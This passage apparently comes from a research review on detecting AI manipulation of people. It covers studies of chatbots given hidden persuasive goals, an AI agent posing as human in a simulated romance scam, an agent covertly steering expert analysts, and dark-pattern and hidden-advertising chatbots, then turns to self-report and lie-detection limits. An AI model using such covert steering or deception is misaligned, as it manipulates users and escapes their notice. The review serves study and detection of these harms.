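- In the finance studies, they could ask to see a professional adviser about using their chosen strategy with their own money, and stake an extra bonus ($1 in the United States) on it. They believed that the stake could double, stay the same or halve.
- In the health studies, which asked them to choose between two food supplements, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply.

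The table shows the share of people who changed their view or took each action. The number in brackets is the odds ratio compared with the cards, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| | Cards | AI with covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39*) | 56% (1.46*) |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83*) | 49% (2.10*) |
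| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25*) | 40% (1.34*) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53*) | 49% (4.76*) |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05*) | 65% (3.44*) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38*) | 62% (1.52*) |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73*) | 59% (1.04) |
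| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42*) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who didn't. In the policy studies, 49% flipped after talking to the AI told to manipulate, which gives odds of 0.96. After reading cards, 31% flipped, which gives odds of 0.46. The ratio of these odds is about 2.1. The share who flipped was only about 1.6 times as large with the AI as with the cards, so the ratio of 2.1 doesn't mean that twice as many people flipped.

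Opinions generally changed more than actions did. In finance, the AI told to manipulate strengthened the views of 49% of people, compared with 17% for the cards, but the two groups asked for an adviser at almost the same rate. In health, the same AI reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but it didn't detectably increase how many paid for a trial. The donations in the policy studies are harder to interpret because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.58, which is consistent with anything from no effect to a fairly substantial one.

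Two of the measures of action need careful interpretation. The policy petition always matched the participant's final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures for the side that the AI or cards had argued for. Someone who still disagreed with the AI therefore could not sign for its side, so part of the increase in signatures may be the change of opinion counted twice. In finance, staking the bonus shows confidence in an allocation but isn't a choice between the two funds.

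The instruction to manipulate made no detectable difference to any of the six actions. It affected three of the six measures of opinion, one in finance and both in health. It had no detectable effect on opinions in the policy conversations, even though it more than tripled the share of replies there that contained manipulative cues.

Opinions changed more when the AI cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user or maligned an out-group, and less when it appealed to guilt or fear. These correlations can't show which cues work, because the AI chose when to use them. For example, it may have appealed to guilt mainly when users were already resisting, in which case the resistance would have caused the appeals.

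All of these results are harder to interpret because the comparison group read cards that were one-sided too. In finance, for example, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. The table therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and a small difference could mean that the AI had little influence or that the cards had a lot. Strong influence from the cards is plausible in health, where they flipped 46% of people, compared with 31% in policy and 35% in finance. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which participants may have found especially convincing. But participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, so it may have been less persuasive there.

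Willingness to act also varied by country. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, although their views strengthened less often. This comparison pools people who talked to an AI with those who read cards, so the AI may not have caused the difference. Still, the share of people who sign or pay in one country is a poor benchmark for another.

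### Approaching a real scam

Researchers can't risk participants' savings, so they have to use harmless substitutes for a real loss. Akbulut and colleagues used invented charities and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. Afterwards, everyone was required to take a quiz to check that they had understood the deception.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text before proposing a fraudulent investment. For a week, 22 people texted with a person and with an AI agent that imitated human texting habits, believing both were human.

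At the end of the study, 46% of participants did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human. According to a news report by Prada, *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026), the request was to download an app, and participants sent about 80% of their messages to the AI.

Each participant dealt with both partners, so the result can't be due to the AI having been assigned more trusting people. But in a group of 22, the percentages amount to about ten people against four, and three different decisions would have halved the gap. Both partners spent a week building trust before making the request, so the experiment can't show how much that week contributed. Downloading an app is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings, and some of the people who agreed to download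 the app would surely have refused to send money.

### What an action leaves open

People may do what an AI asks without believing what it tells them. A participant may sign a petition to end an awkward conversation, or give 20 pence because keeping the whole pound feels mean. If manipulation can work by pressure, as some philosophers hold, such cases can count as manipulation, and a test that measures only changes in belief will miss them.

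People may also come to believe something and do nothing about it. Someone convinced that a supplement works may not want to give up a bonus for it, or may already have plenty at home. It can also take years for a person to have a reason to act on a new belief, as when a voter changes her mind about a tax long before the next election. If a person hasn't acted, we can't conclude that the AI didn't change their beliefs.

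The hardest cases are people who would have acted anyway. In the policy studies, 34% of people signed a petition after reading the cards, but every group saw one-sided material, so the studies can't show how many would have signed without it. As with the people who switched funds, a comparison group could at best show how many extra people signed, without identifying them. The father's bank records can show his daughter when he moved his savings and how much, but they would look the same if he had been meaning to make the transfer for years.

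## Asking people whether they were influenced

The father may know things that his bank records can't show. His daughter could ask him what he thinks of the robotics fund now, what he thought of it before he opened the chat, why he moved the money, and whether the chatbot influenced him. To answer the first question, he only needs to know his current opinion. The second requires him to remember an earlier opinion, the third to know what caused his decision, and the fourth to know what he would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

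People asked whether an AI system influenced them might lie, perhaps out of embarrassment. They can also answer wrongly when they are trying to be truthful, and psychologists have studied how this happens for half a century.

### What people think now and what they thought before

People can be vague about their own present opinions, even though they are usually the best source on them. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 passers-by to rate their agreement with moral statements, including one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email. A hidden patch of glue on the clipboard then swapped two of the statements for their opposites, leaving the ratings unchanged. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. About half argued clearly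 for the opposite of what they had first marked.

Politeness can't be the whole explanation, though some people may have noticed the switch and chosen not to mention it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports a later, similar experiment with political questions. Participants' own ratings moved towards the false answers and were still closer to them a week later. So asking someone to explain an opinion can help to create it. If a daughter says to her father, "So you prefer risky funds now?", he might give a good defence of a preference he had barely formed.

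Memories of earlier opinions are even less reliable. George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested them in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). High school students gave their opinions on a long list of issues, including busing children between districts to integrate schools. Up to two weeks later, students who agreed about busing discussed it in small groups. Each group also included a student who secretly worked for the researchers and had prepared arguments for the other side.

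The discussions changed many students' minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers as exactly as possible and warned them that the answers would be checked. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers well, but the participants recalled answers much closer to their new opinions. According to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who described the experiment a few years later, none of the students reported that the discussion had changed their position.

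An error like this hides the change we are looking for. Suppose the father would have rated the robotics fund at 30 out of 100 before the chat and rates it at 60 now. If he remembers his old rating as 50, he will report a shift of 10 points when the true shift was 30.

The experiment covered a single heated issue, and students who had just changed sides in front of their classmates may have wanted to look consistent. But Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found the same kind of error in people who had only read a one-sided text about spanking children (*Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change*, 2018). Michael Ross made a more important correction in 1989, arguing that people infer their past opinions from their present ones and from their assumptions about how much they have changed. Most people assume that their opinions are stable, so they underestimate change, while people who expect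 to have changed overestimate it. In an experiment by Ross and Michael Conway (1984), students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, though the course did not detectably improve their grades. Someone who has read several articles about manipulative chatbots might likewise remember having been more cautious than they were.

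### The reasons people give

The classic evidence that people misjudge their own reasons is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of its experiments, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, they talked about the knit or the workmanship, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

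In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Having "ocean" and "moon" on the list raised the share who named Tide from about 10% to 20%, but people tended to say they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that such explanations closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common-sense theories about what influences people, so their explanations are right only when those theories are correct.

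Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this was an unfair test. The researchers knew that the word list mattered because they could compare people who had seen it with people who hadn't. Each participant had seen only one list, so they couldn't make that comparison. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, also questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about position. If they examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair that seemed no worse than the others, position affected them only by setting the order. A shopper who said she had compared the knit might have been accurately describing what she did.

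Johansson and Hall's earlier work avoids part of this difficulty, because participants explained a choice they had never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in no more than 13% of these rounds. Otherwise, they gave reasons, sometimes citing features such as earrings that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice such a switch if someone tried it on them.

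How the interviewer asks makes a large difference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the trick in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but first had an interviewer guide some participants back through the moment of choosing, step by step, asking what they had looked at and in what order. About 80% of these participants detected the switch, compared with about a third of the others. The study was small, and a long conversation about one photograph gives people more time to memorise it. But the result suggests that people fail partly because the bare question "Why did you choose this?" prompts them to justify their choice.

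### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

None of these experiments involved AI, and professional judgement might differ from a low-stakes choice like picking stockings. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

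The analysts had about an hour to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. On the way, they had to make four decisions on which competent analysts could disagree:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- which of two standard methods of comparison to use
- whether to assess all the farms or only those enrolled in the programme
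- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

For each of these decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know that anyone had assigned the agent's opinions.

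On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin had picked that option, so they would have matched it about 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. The researchers' main estimate expresses this result as a difference of 72 percentage points. If 86% of people follow the agent whichever option it favours, then 86% choose the first option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the second, which is a difference of 72 points. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

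The effect on the final recommendation was weaker and uncertain. The agent's opinion increased the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, but if the agent had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). The analysts may still not have reached their conclusions independently, because the earlier decisions affected what the data seemed to show. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is rather uncertain because there were only 50 recommendations to predict.

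The researchers then asked the analysts about their work. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

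Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, but it is easy to read too much into the 15% figure. An analyst asked to justify a statistical method will normally explain why it is suitable, and she can leave out where she heard of it without denying that it came from the agent. The repeated arguments may even have been her real reasons, if she found them convincing. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. The ownership question came closer to asking about influence, and nearly half of the analysts did not claim the recommendation as mainly theirs.

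KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had expressed one. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so they would truthfully answer no if asked, "Did the AI change your mind?"

The trial has several limits. With 50 people, the margin of error is about 10 points on the 15% and 12 on the 77%, though the 72-point effect is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That can't have affected the coin flips, but it is a weaker guarantee than registering beforehand. The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

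The agent was also honest, and influenced people mainly by arguing for only one side. The trial shows that people can leave an AI out when they explain a decision it helped settle. It doesn't show how they would describe an agent that had lied to them, or how much of the 86% was due to the agent for any one analyst.

### Asking directly about the AI

Other researchers have asked people more directly, with mixed results. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten points in the two conversations, the chatbot used a dark pattern, a manipulative design feature such as flattery or a slanted comparison between two hotels, and the participant then had to make a choice. Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% flagged none of the ten.

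Some participants had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked and named the suspected dark pattern whenever a separate AI model detected one. The group that could dismiss the warning followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the group without a dog. The difference was clearest for the hotels, where 13% of the warned group chose the more expensive, lower-rated one, compared with 50% of the unwarned group. Yet when both groups later rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7, their averages did not differ significantly (3.1 for the warned group and 3.5 for the unwarned group).

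That answer is surprising because, judging by the detector's error rates, each participant had just seen about 13 warnings. Perhaps participants had stopped believing the warnings, since about four of the 13 came at points where the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. They may also have thought that a compliment about their taste in museums hardly counted as a dark pattern. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest increase in awareness. The question was also about the conversation itself, so people who noticed every trick should have given the same answer whether they resisted or gave in.

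Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more followed its steering more often (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of dark patterns (−0.33). If this pattern is real, asking people whether they were influenced will miss manipulation most often among those who are most easily steered. But these analyses were exploratory, and the researchers measured trust only after the conversations, so people may have trusted AI more because they had noticed nothing suspicious.

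*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), published a month later, gives a more favourable picture. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of investing to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI, and rank them again. They had assigned the AI its own ranking in advance. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job, age, income and values, without changing the evidence or the recommended ranking.

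With the personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. Reported influence also rose, from an average of 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale built from three statements about how much the AI had affected the decision. Seven other ratings, including trust in the AI, its intelligence and the quality of its replies, did not change detectably, so a survey that asked only about trust would have missed the difference.

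This link between groups is weak evidence about any individual. Reported influence differed by 0.41 standard deviations, so if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the personal arguments would report more influence only about 61% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings. People who initially disagreed more with the AI moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), partly because they had more room to move, but they did not report significantly more influence (0.12). Even the group without personal arguments rated the AI's influence above the middle of the scale, although 65% of them had kept their ranking. Some may have meant that the AI had reassured them. A rating of 5 out of 7 is therefore informative only alongside the ratings of a comparison group.

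People may have registered the influence in Rahman and colleagues' study because it was easy to see. Participants had committed to a ranking minutes earlier and could see it beside the AI's ranking throughout the conversation. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly had no recorded opinion to compare with the agent's, and the travellers in *AI Watchdog* had to find the steering in the wording of a few messages. The questions also differed, since only Rahman and colleagues asked about the effect on the person's own decision. With so many other differences between the studies, the idea that visibility mattered remains a guess, but an experiment could test it by showing some people their first answer and hiding it from others.

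To report influence accurately, people must also know what the AI was arguing for. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI's response to each, and rate them again. They also asked which side the AI had taken. In surprisingly many cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it. Such a person could sincerely report having agreed with the AI even though their ratings had moved the other way. Any survey about influence would benefit from asking which side the AI took, a question that takes a few seconds to answer.

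Hidden advertising is harder to report because people don't know there is anything to notice. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Some participants had no advertisements, some had unlabelled ones and some had labelled ones. They struggled to detect the advertisements, and rated the answers more highly when the advertisements were unlabelled. Once they learned about the practice, they called it manipulative and intrusive. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where an AI agent nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books, fewer than one in four participants noticed that it was steering them.

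The participants in Tang and Shin's study gave two honest but opposite answers. They first described how the conversation had felt, then judged a practice that the researchers had just revealed. Neither answer shows whether the advertisements affected what anyone would buy. Similarly, if the daughter tells her father about the commission on the robotics fund and then asks whether the chatbot manipulated him, his answer will be about the commission.

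Satisfaction is an even poorer guide. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, whose assistants secretly steered people towards bad purchases and unhealthy ways of coping, participants also said whether the assistant had been helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports the answers:

| Share calling the assistant helpful | Neutral assistant | Two assistants with a hidden aim |
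|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional troubles | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

Treating "not helpful" as a warning sign would have given poor sensitivity but good specificity for purchases, flagging between 13% and 21% of the people whose assistant had a hidden aim and 2.5% of those with the neutral assistant. For emotional troubles, it would have flagged 13.5% of people with one of the misaligned assistants and 12.8% of people with the neutral one, too small a difference to distinguish the two groups.

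### Rating how persuasive something is

Researchers who want to avoid measuring beliefs twice sometimes show people a message and ask how persuasive it is. Health campaigns have long chosen posters and leaflets this way. Daniel O'Keefe tested this method in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), using 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both the ratings and the actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

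An earlier meta-analysis by James Dillard, Kirsten Weber and Renata Vail (2007) had found a more encouraging correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness. The results conflict partly because the two figures measure different things. A correlation across people can arise because those who already like a message's conclusion both rate it highly and end up agreeing with it, and such a correlation doesn't help anyone choose between two messages. Seth Noar, Joshua Barker and Marco Yzer replied to O'Keefe that he had combined very different questions. Asking whether a message is convincing differs from asking whether it makes you personally want to stop smoking, and the second question may predict behaviour better.

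The same weakness affects studies of AI. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than a person's, but their donations did not detectably differ. So a high rating doesn't show that a chatbot changed what people did, and anyone using such ratings to pick the less persuasive of two models could easily pick the wrong one.

### Wording and timing the questions

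Asking the father is still the best way to learn whether he had been thinking about riskier funds since the spring, what his former colleague told him, and whether he felt rushed. His answers can reveal other causes, and his daughter can check some of them against his emails or search history. The reasons he gives are also useful, even if they are not the true causes, because she can compare them with the chat log. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts' justifications contained traces of the agent's arguments that the analysts seldom pointed out. A phrase that matches the log shows that an argument reached him, though he could also have heard it elsewhere.

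His own account of whether the chatbot influenced him deserves less weight, whichever answer he gives. People who have changed their minds often don't know it, so a denial doesn't rule out influence. If he says he was influenced, the conversation might only have confirmed what he already thought, or he might want to blame someone else for the loss.

The best time to ask for an opinion is before the conversation, as in an experiment. At work, KIberblick suggests that people write down which way they lean before prompting an agent. An employer could ask a reviewer to record a provisional decision before opening the AI's recommendation. Recording a view first may also make people harder to persuade, because they have committed themselves to it.

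Questions about reasons should come during the decision if possible, or soon after it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they do a task, but less accurately when they have to reconstruct it later or explain why. An analyst working with an AI agent would therefore answer a short question at each decision, such as "Which options did you consider?", instead of one questionnaire at the end.

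In an interview after the event, the order of the questions matters because each can suggest an answer to the next. A sensible interviewer begins with the person's present opinion and then goes through the decision step by step, as Petitmengin's interviewers did. The next questions are about where the important facts and arguments came from, with the AI as one possible source among several. After that, the interviewer asks what the AI recommended and whether the person would have decided differently without it. Facts the person doesn't know, such as a hidden commission, should be revealed last.

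Questions should be about events the person could have noticed. "Did it tell you there was a deadline?" is easier to answer than "Did it manipulate you?", because the second question also requires the person to decide what counts as manipulation. In a study, people who talked to a neutral AI should answer the same questions, because their answers show how often people report influence or pressure when none was intended.

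The daughter has missed the best time to do most of this. But before she mentions the chatbot, she can still ask her father when he first thought of moving the money and what he had read or heard by then.

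## How well an observer can judge, and what lie detection teaches

The father's account of why he moved his savings may be wrong, so his daughter might hope to learn more by watching whether he hesitates when she mentions the fund or defends it too fiercely. A manager might hope to notice if an AI system has manipulated the employee who checks its work, and a psychiatrist might look for similar signs in a patient.

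Few researchers have directly tested whether observers can tell that someone else has been persuaded, let alone manipulated. The closest well-studied task is telling whether someone is lying. The two tasks differ in an important way, but research on lie detection shows how much an observer can learn from another person's manner.

### How often people spot a lie

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute, usually on video with sound. They had no special training and could not look anything up. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

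Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other presumed experts were not detectably more accurate than laypeople who judged the same statements. Observers who saw the speaker but heard nothing were right only 50.5% of the time. Having seen the speaker before helped a little, raising accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9% in experiments that compared observers with and without that exposure.

Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Judges watching silent video believed 47% of them, compared with 54% of speakers without one. A father defending a bad investment to his sceptical daughter very much wants her to believe him, so he may look evasive even if no chatbot influenced his decision.

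### Discrimination and bias

Judges in these experiments called about 56% of statements true, although usually only half were. This tendency to believe is called truth bias. Discrimination is the ability to respond differently to truths and lies. If half the statements are lies, a judge who believes everything scores 50%, by recognising every truth and missing every lie. A judge who believes nothing also scores 50%, and neither can discriminate.

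Truths seem slightly more honest on average than lies, and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. Bond and DePaulo found an average d′ of 0.24, which means the impressions of honesty given by truths and lies overlap by about 90% if both are bell-shaped. We can picture each judge as believing any statement that seems honest enough to pass some cutoff. A stricter cutoff catches more lies but rejects more truths, and doesn't change d′. With a d′ of 0.24, even the best cutoff would make only 54.8% of judgments correct, so removing the truth bias would barely improve accuracy.

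Making judges suspicious therefore does little to improve their accuracy. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes experiments in which warned judges caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A manager warned about manipulative AI might similarly suspect more staff of having been manipulated without getting better at identifying which ones were.

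### Wrong signs or weak signs

People in most countries say that liars avoid eye contact, but this is not a useful sign of lying. Training could help judges if they fail because they look for the wrong signs, but it would help little if there are hardly any good signs to look for.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations by splitting judges' accuracy into three parts. They measured accuracy as the correlation between lying and being judged a liar:

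0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well a speaker's behaviour predicts lying, the 0.63 how well it predicts the judges' verdicts, and the 0.93 how closely the two sets of predictions match. The last figure is high because the behaviour that makes people look like liars is largely the behaviour that goes with lying. Perfect matching would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23, whereas the same judges would reach 0.59 if behaviour revealed lying perfectly. The more likely explanation for their low accuracy is therefore that good signs of lying are scarce.

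Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other figures, assuming that the part of lying that behaviour doesn't predict is unrelated to the part of the verdicts it doesn't predict. Relaxing that assumption would lower the figure to between 0.73 and 0.86, but the weakness of the signs would still be the main limit on observers' accuracy.

The judges also seemed not to know what they were reacting to. Their verdicts correlated only weakly with eye contact (−0.15) and much more strongly with whether the speaker seemed incompetent (0.59). Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, observers can give a reason that had little to do with their verdict. If the daughter says she knew something was wrong because her father wouldn't look at her, she may be mistaken about why she thought so.

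Weak signs are more useful in combination. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), Hartwig and Bond examined 144 samples in which a statistical model had predicted lying from several behaviours at once. They estimated that such models would classify about 68% of new statements correctly. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between trivial lies and highly motivated ones, most of which were told to cover up a crime. But researchers can fit such a model only if they already have many statements from similar situations and know which are lies.

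Levine objects to relying on such signs at all. In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018), he compared reviews from different years. A 1981 review found that liars' voices were higher in pitch than truth-tellers' by 2.26 standard deviations, but a 2003 review found a difference of only 0.21. The 2003 review also found no difference in hand movements across 29 studies, while a 2007 review of only five studies found a difference of 0.38. Levine concludes that effects tend to shrink as evidence accumulates.

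That could be consistent with the 68%. Levine points out in a later article that a behaviour can be a good sign of lying in one person and a misleading one in another. A model fitted to one group of speakers may therefore work well on similar speakers and badly on others.

The same article describes people whose manner misleads almost everyone, such as smooth liars and awkward but honest people. Because observers tend to make the same mistakes about them, agreement between observers is weaker evidence than it seems. If three relatives say the father "isn't himself", they may all be reacting to the same nervous manner.

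### Accuracy depends on how many people are lying

In most of the samples that Bond and DePaulo analysed (343 of 384), judges heard equal numbers of lies and truths. Lies are much rarer in most of everyday life. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine proposed a simple model of how this affects a judge's score:

Overall accuracy = truth accuracy × share of truths + lie accuracy × share of lies

If half the statements are lies, accuracy is 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.5, or 54%. If 10% are lies, it rises to 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1, or 59.6%, even though the judge is no more perceptive. Believing everyone would then score 90%. The judge would also call about 40 of every 100 statements lies, and fewer than five of those 40 would be lies, so the positive predictive value is very low.

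Serota, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, with an average correlation of 0.61, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it, and whether or not they already knew the speaker.

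The calculation assumes that judges are equally trusting in every setting. Bond and DePaulo point out that people may be more suspicious where they expect more lies, and that liars may prefer targets who trust them. Levine and Serota reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), focusing on the difference in accuracy between truths and lies, the implications of using equal numbers of each, and truth bias.

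Their reanalysis draws on Levine's truth-default theory, according to which people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. In an experiment, researchers provide that prompt when they ask whether the speaker is lying. Levine argues that without a prompt, people detect almost no lies at the time. His favourite example is the experimenter's assistant who poses as an ordinary participant, like the student planted in each group in the school busing experiment. Real participants almost never suspect such assistants.

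Even 54% may therefore overstate how much people notice when nobody has told them to look. If a reviewer repeats an AI agent's arguments, a colleague with no reason to think about manipulation could easily take them for the reviewer's own.

### Lie detection by machine

Software can examine far more statements than a person can. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 computer models that classify written or transcribed statements as true or deceptive. Their estimated average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were true and half were deceptive. Large language models were no more accurate than older statistical methods.

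Even that figure is probably too high for statements unlike those a model was trained on. Researchers tested only 24% of the models in the review on a different dataset, and accuracy there was about 5 percentage points lower. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth could be fully checked. Some reports relied on people's impressions of who was lying, although people are poor judges of that.

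The models also performed poorly when the categories were unequal in size. When 90% of statements belonged to one category, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% achieved by always choosing that category.

Most of these systems learned from examples labelled true or false. Without such examples, general-purpose language models have done about as well as people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 39,200 judgments about 700 statements and were right 54.6% of the time. For each judgment, the researchers gave the model the principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs they also included relevant passages from the theory's main publications, but this did not improve accuracy.

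The choice of theory changed the models' bias much more than their accuracy. Depending on the theory, the models classified between 32% and 88% of statements as true, but their accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

A high score can be misleading, as one set of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game shows. About 84% of the denials were true, so believing every student would have given a score of 84%. Using truth-default theory without the extra passages, the models scored 74%. They believed 85% of the honest students and 83% of the cheaters, so they could barely tell the two groups apart.

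| Judge | Information available | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People (Bond and DePaulo) | The statement, seen or heard once | 54% |
| Language models (Markowitz and Levine) | The written statement and a theory of deception | 55% |
| Statistical models (Hartwig and Bond) | Several behaviours, and similar statements known to be true or false | 68% |
| Text classifiers (Loconte and colleagues) | The written statement and, usually, labelled examples | 74% |

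The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different statements. Changing a language model's role or type hasn't solved the problem either. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a best result of 57.7%. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. According to *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), models trained to reason step by step rated statements as true less often than other models did, but still more often than people did. Several of them did well on truths but poorly on lies.

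Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may do better, though even they can't find signs of lying in a statement that contains none. Loconte and colleagues attribute much of the 70–75% ceiling to how researchers collect and label statements, so better data might also raise it.

### Why a manipulated person doesn't look like a liar

A liar knows the truth and tries to hide it. Theories about the signs of lying assume that this feels different from telling the truth, for example because it takes more effort or makes the liar afraid of being caught. But a manipulated person usually believes what they are saying. If the chatbot invented a deadline and the father repeats it to his daughter, he is saying something false without lying. A perfect lie detector would show that he was being honest, but his daughter still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had manipulated him.

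The research on lying mostly leaves out people who are sincerely mistaken. In their 2014 analysis, Hartwig and Bond excluded false memories that someone had suggested to the speaker, unless the speaker was knowingly lying about them. Their figure of 68% therefore doesn't apply to these people.

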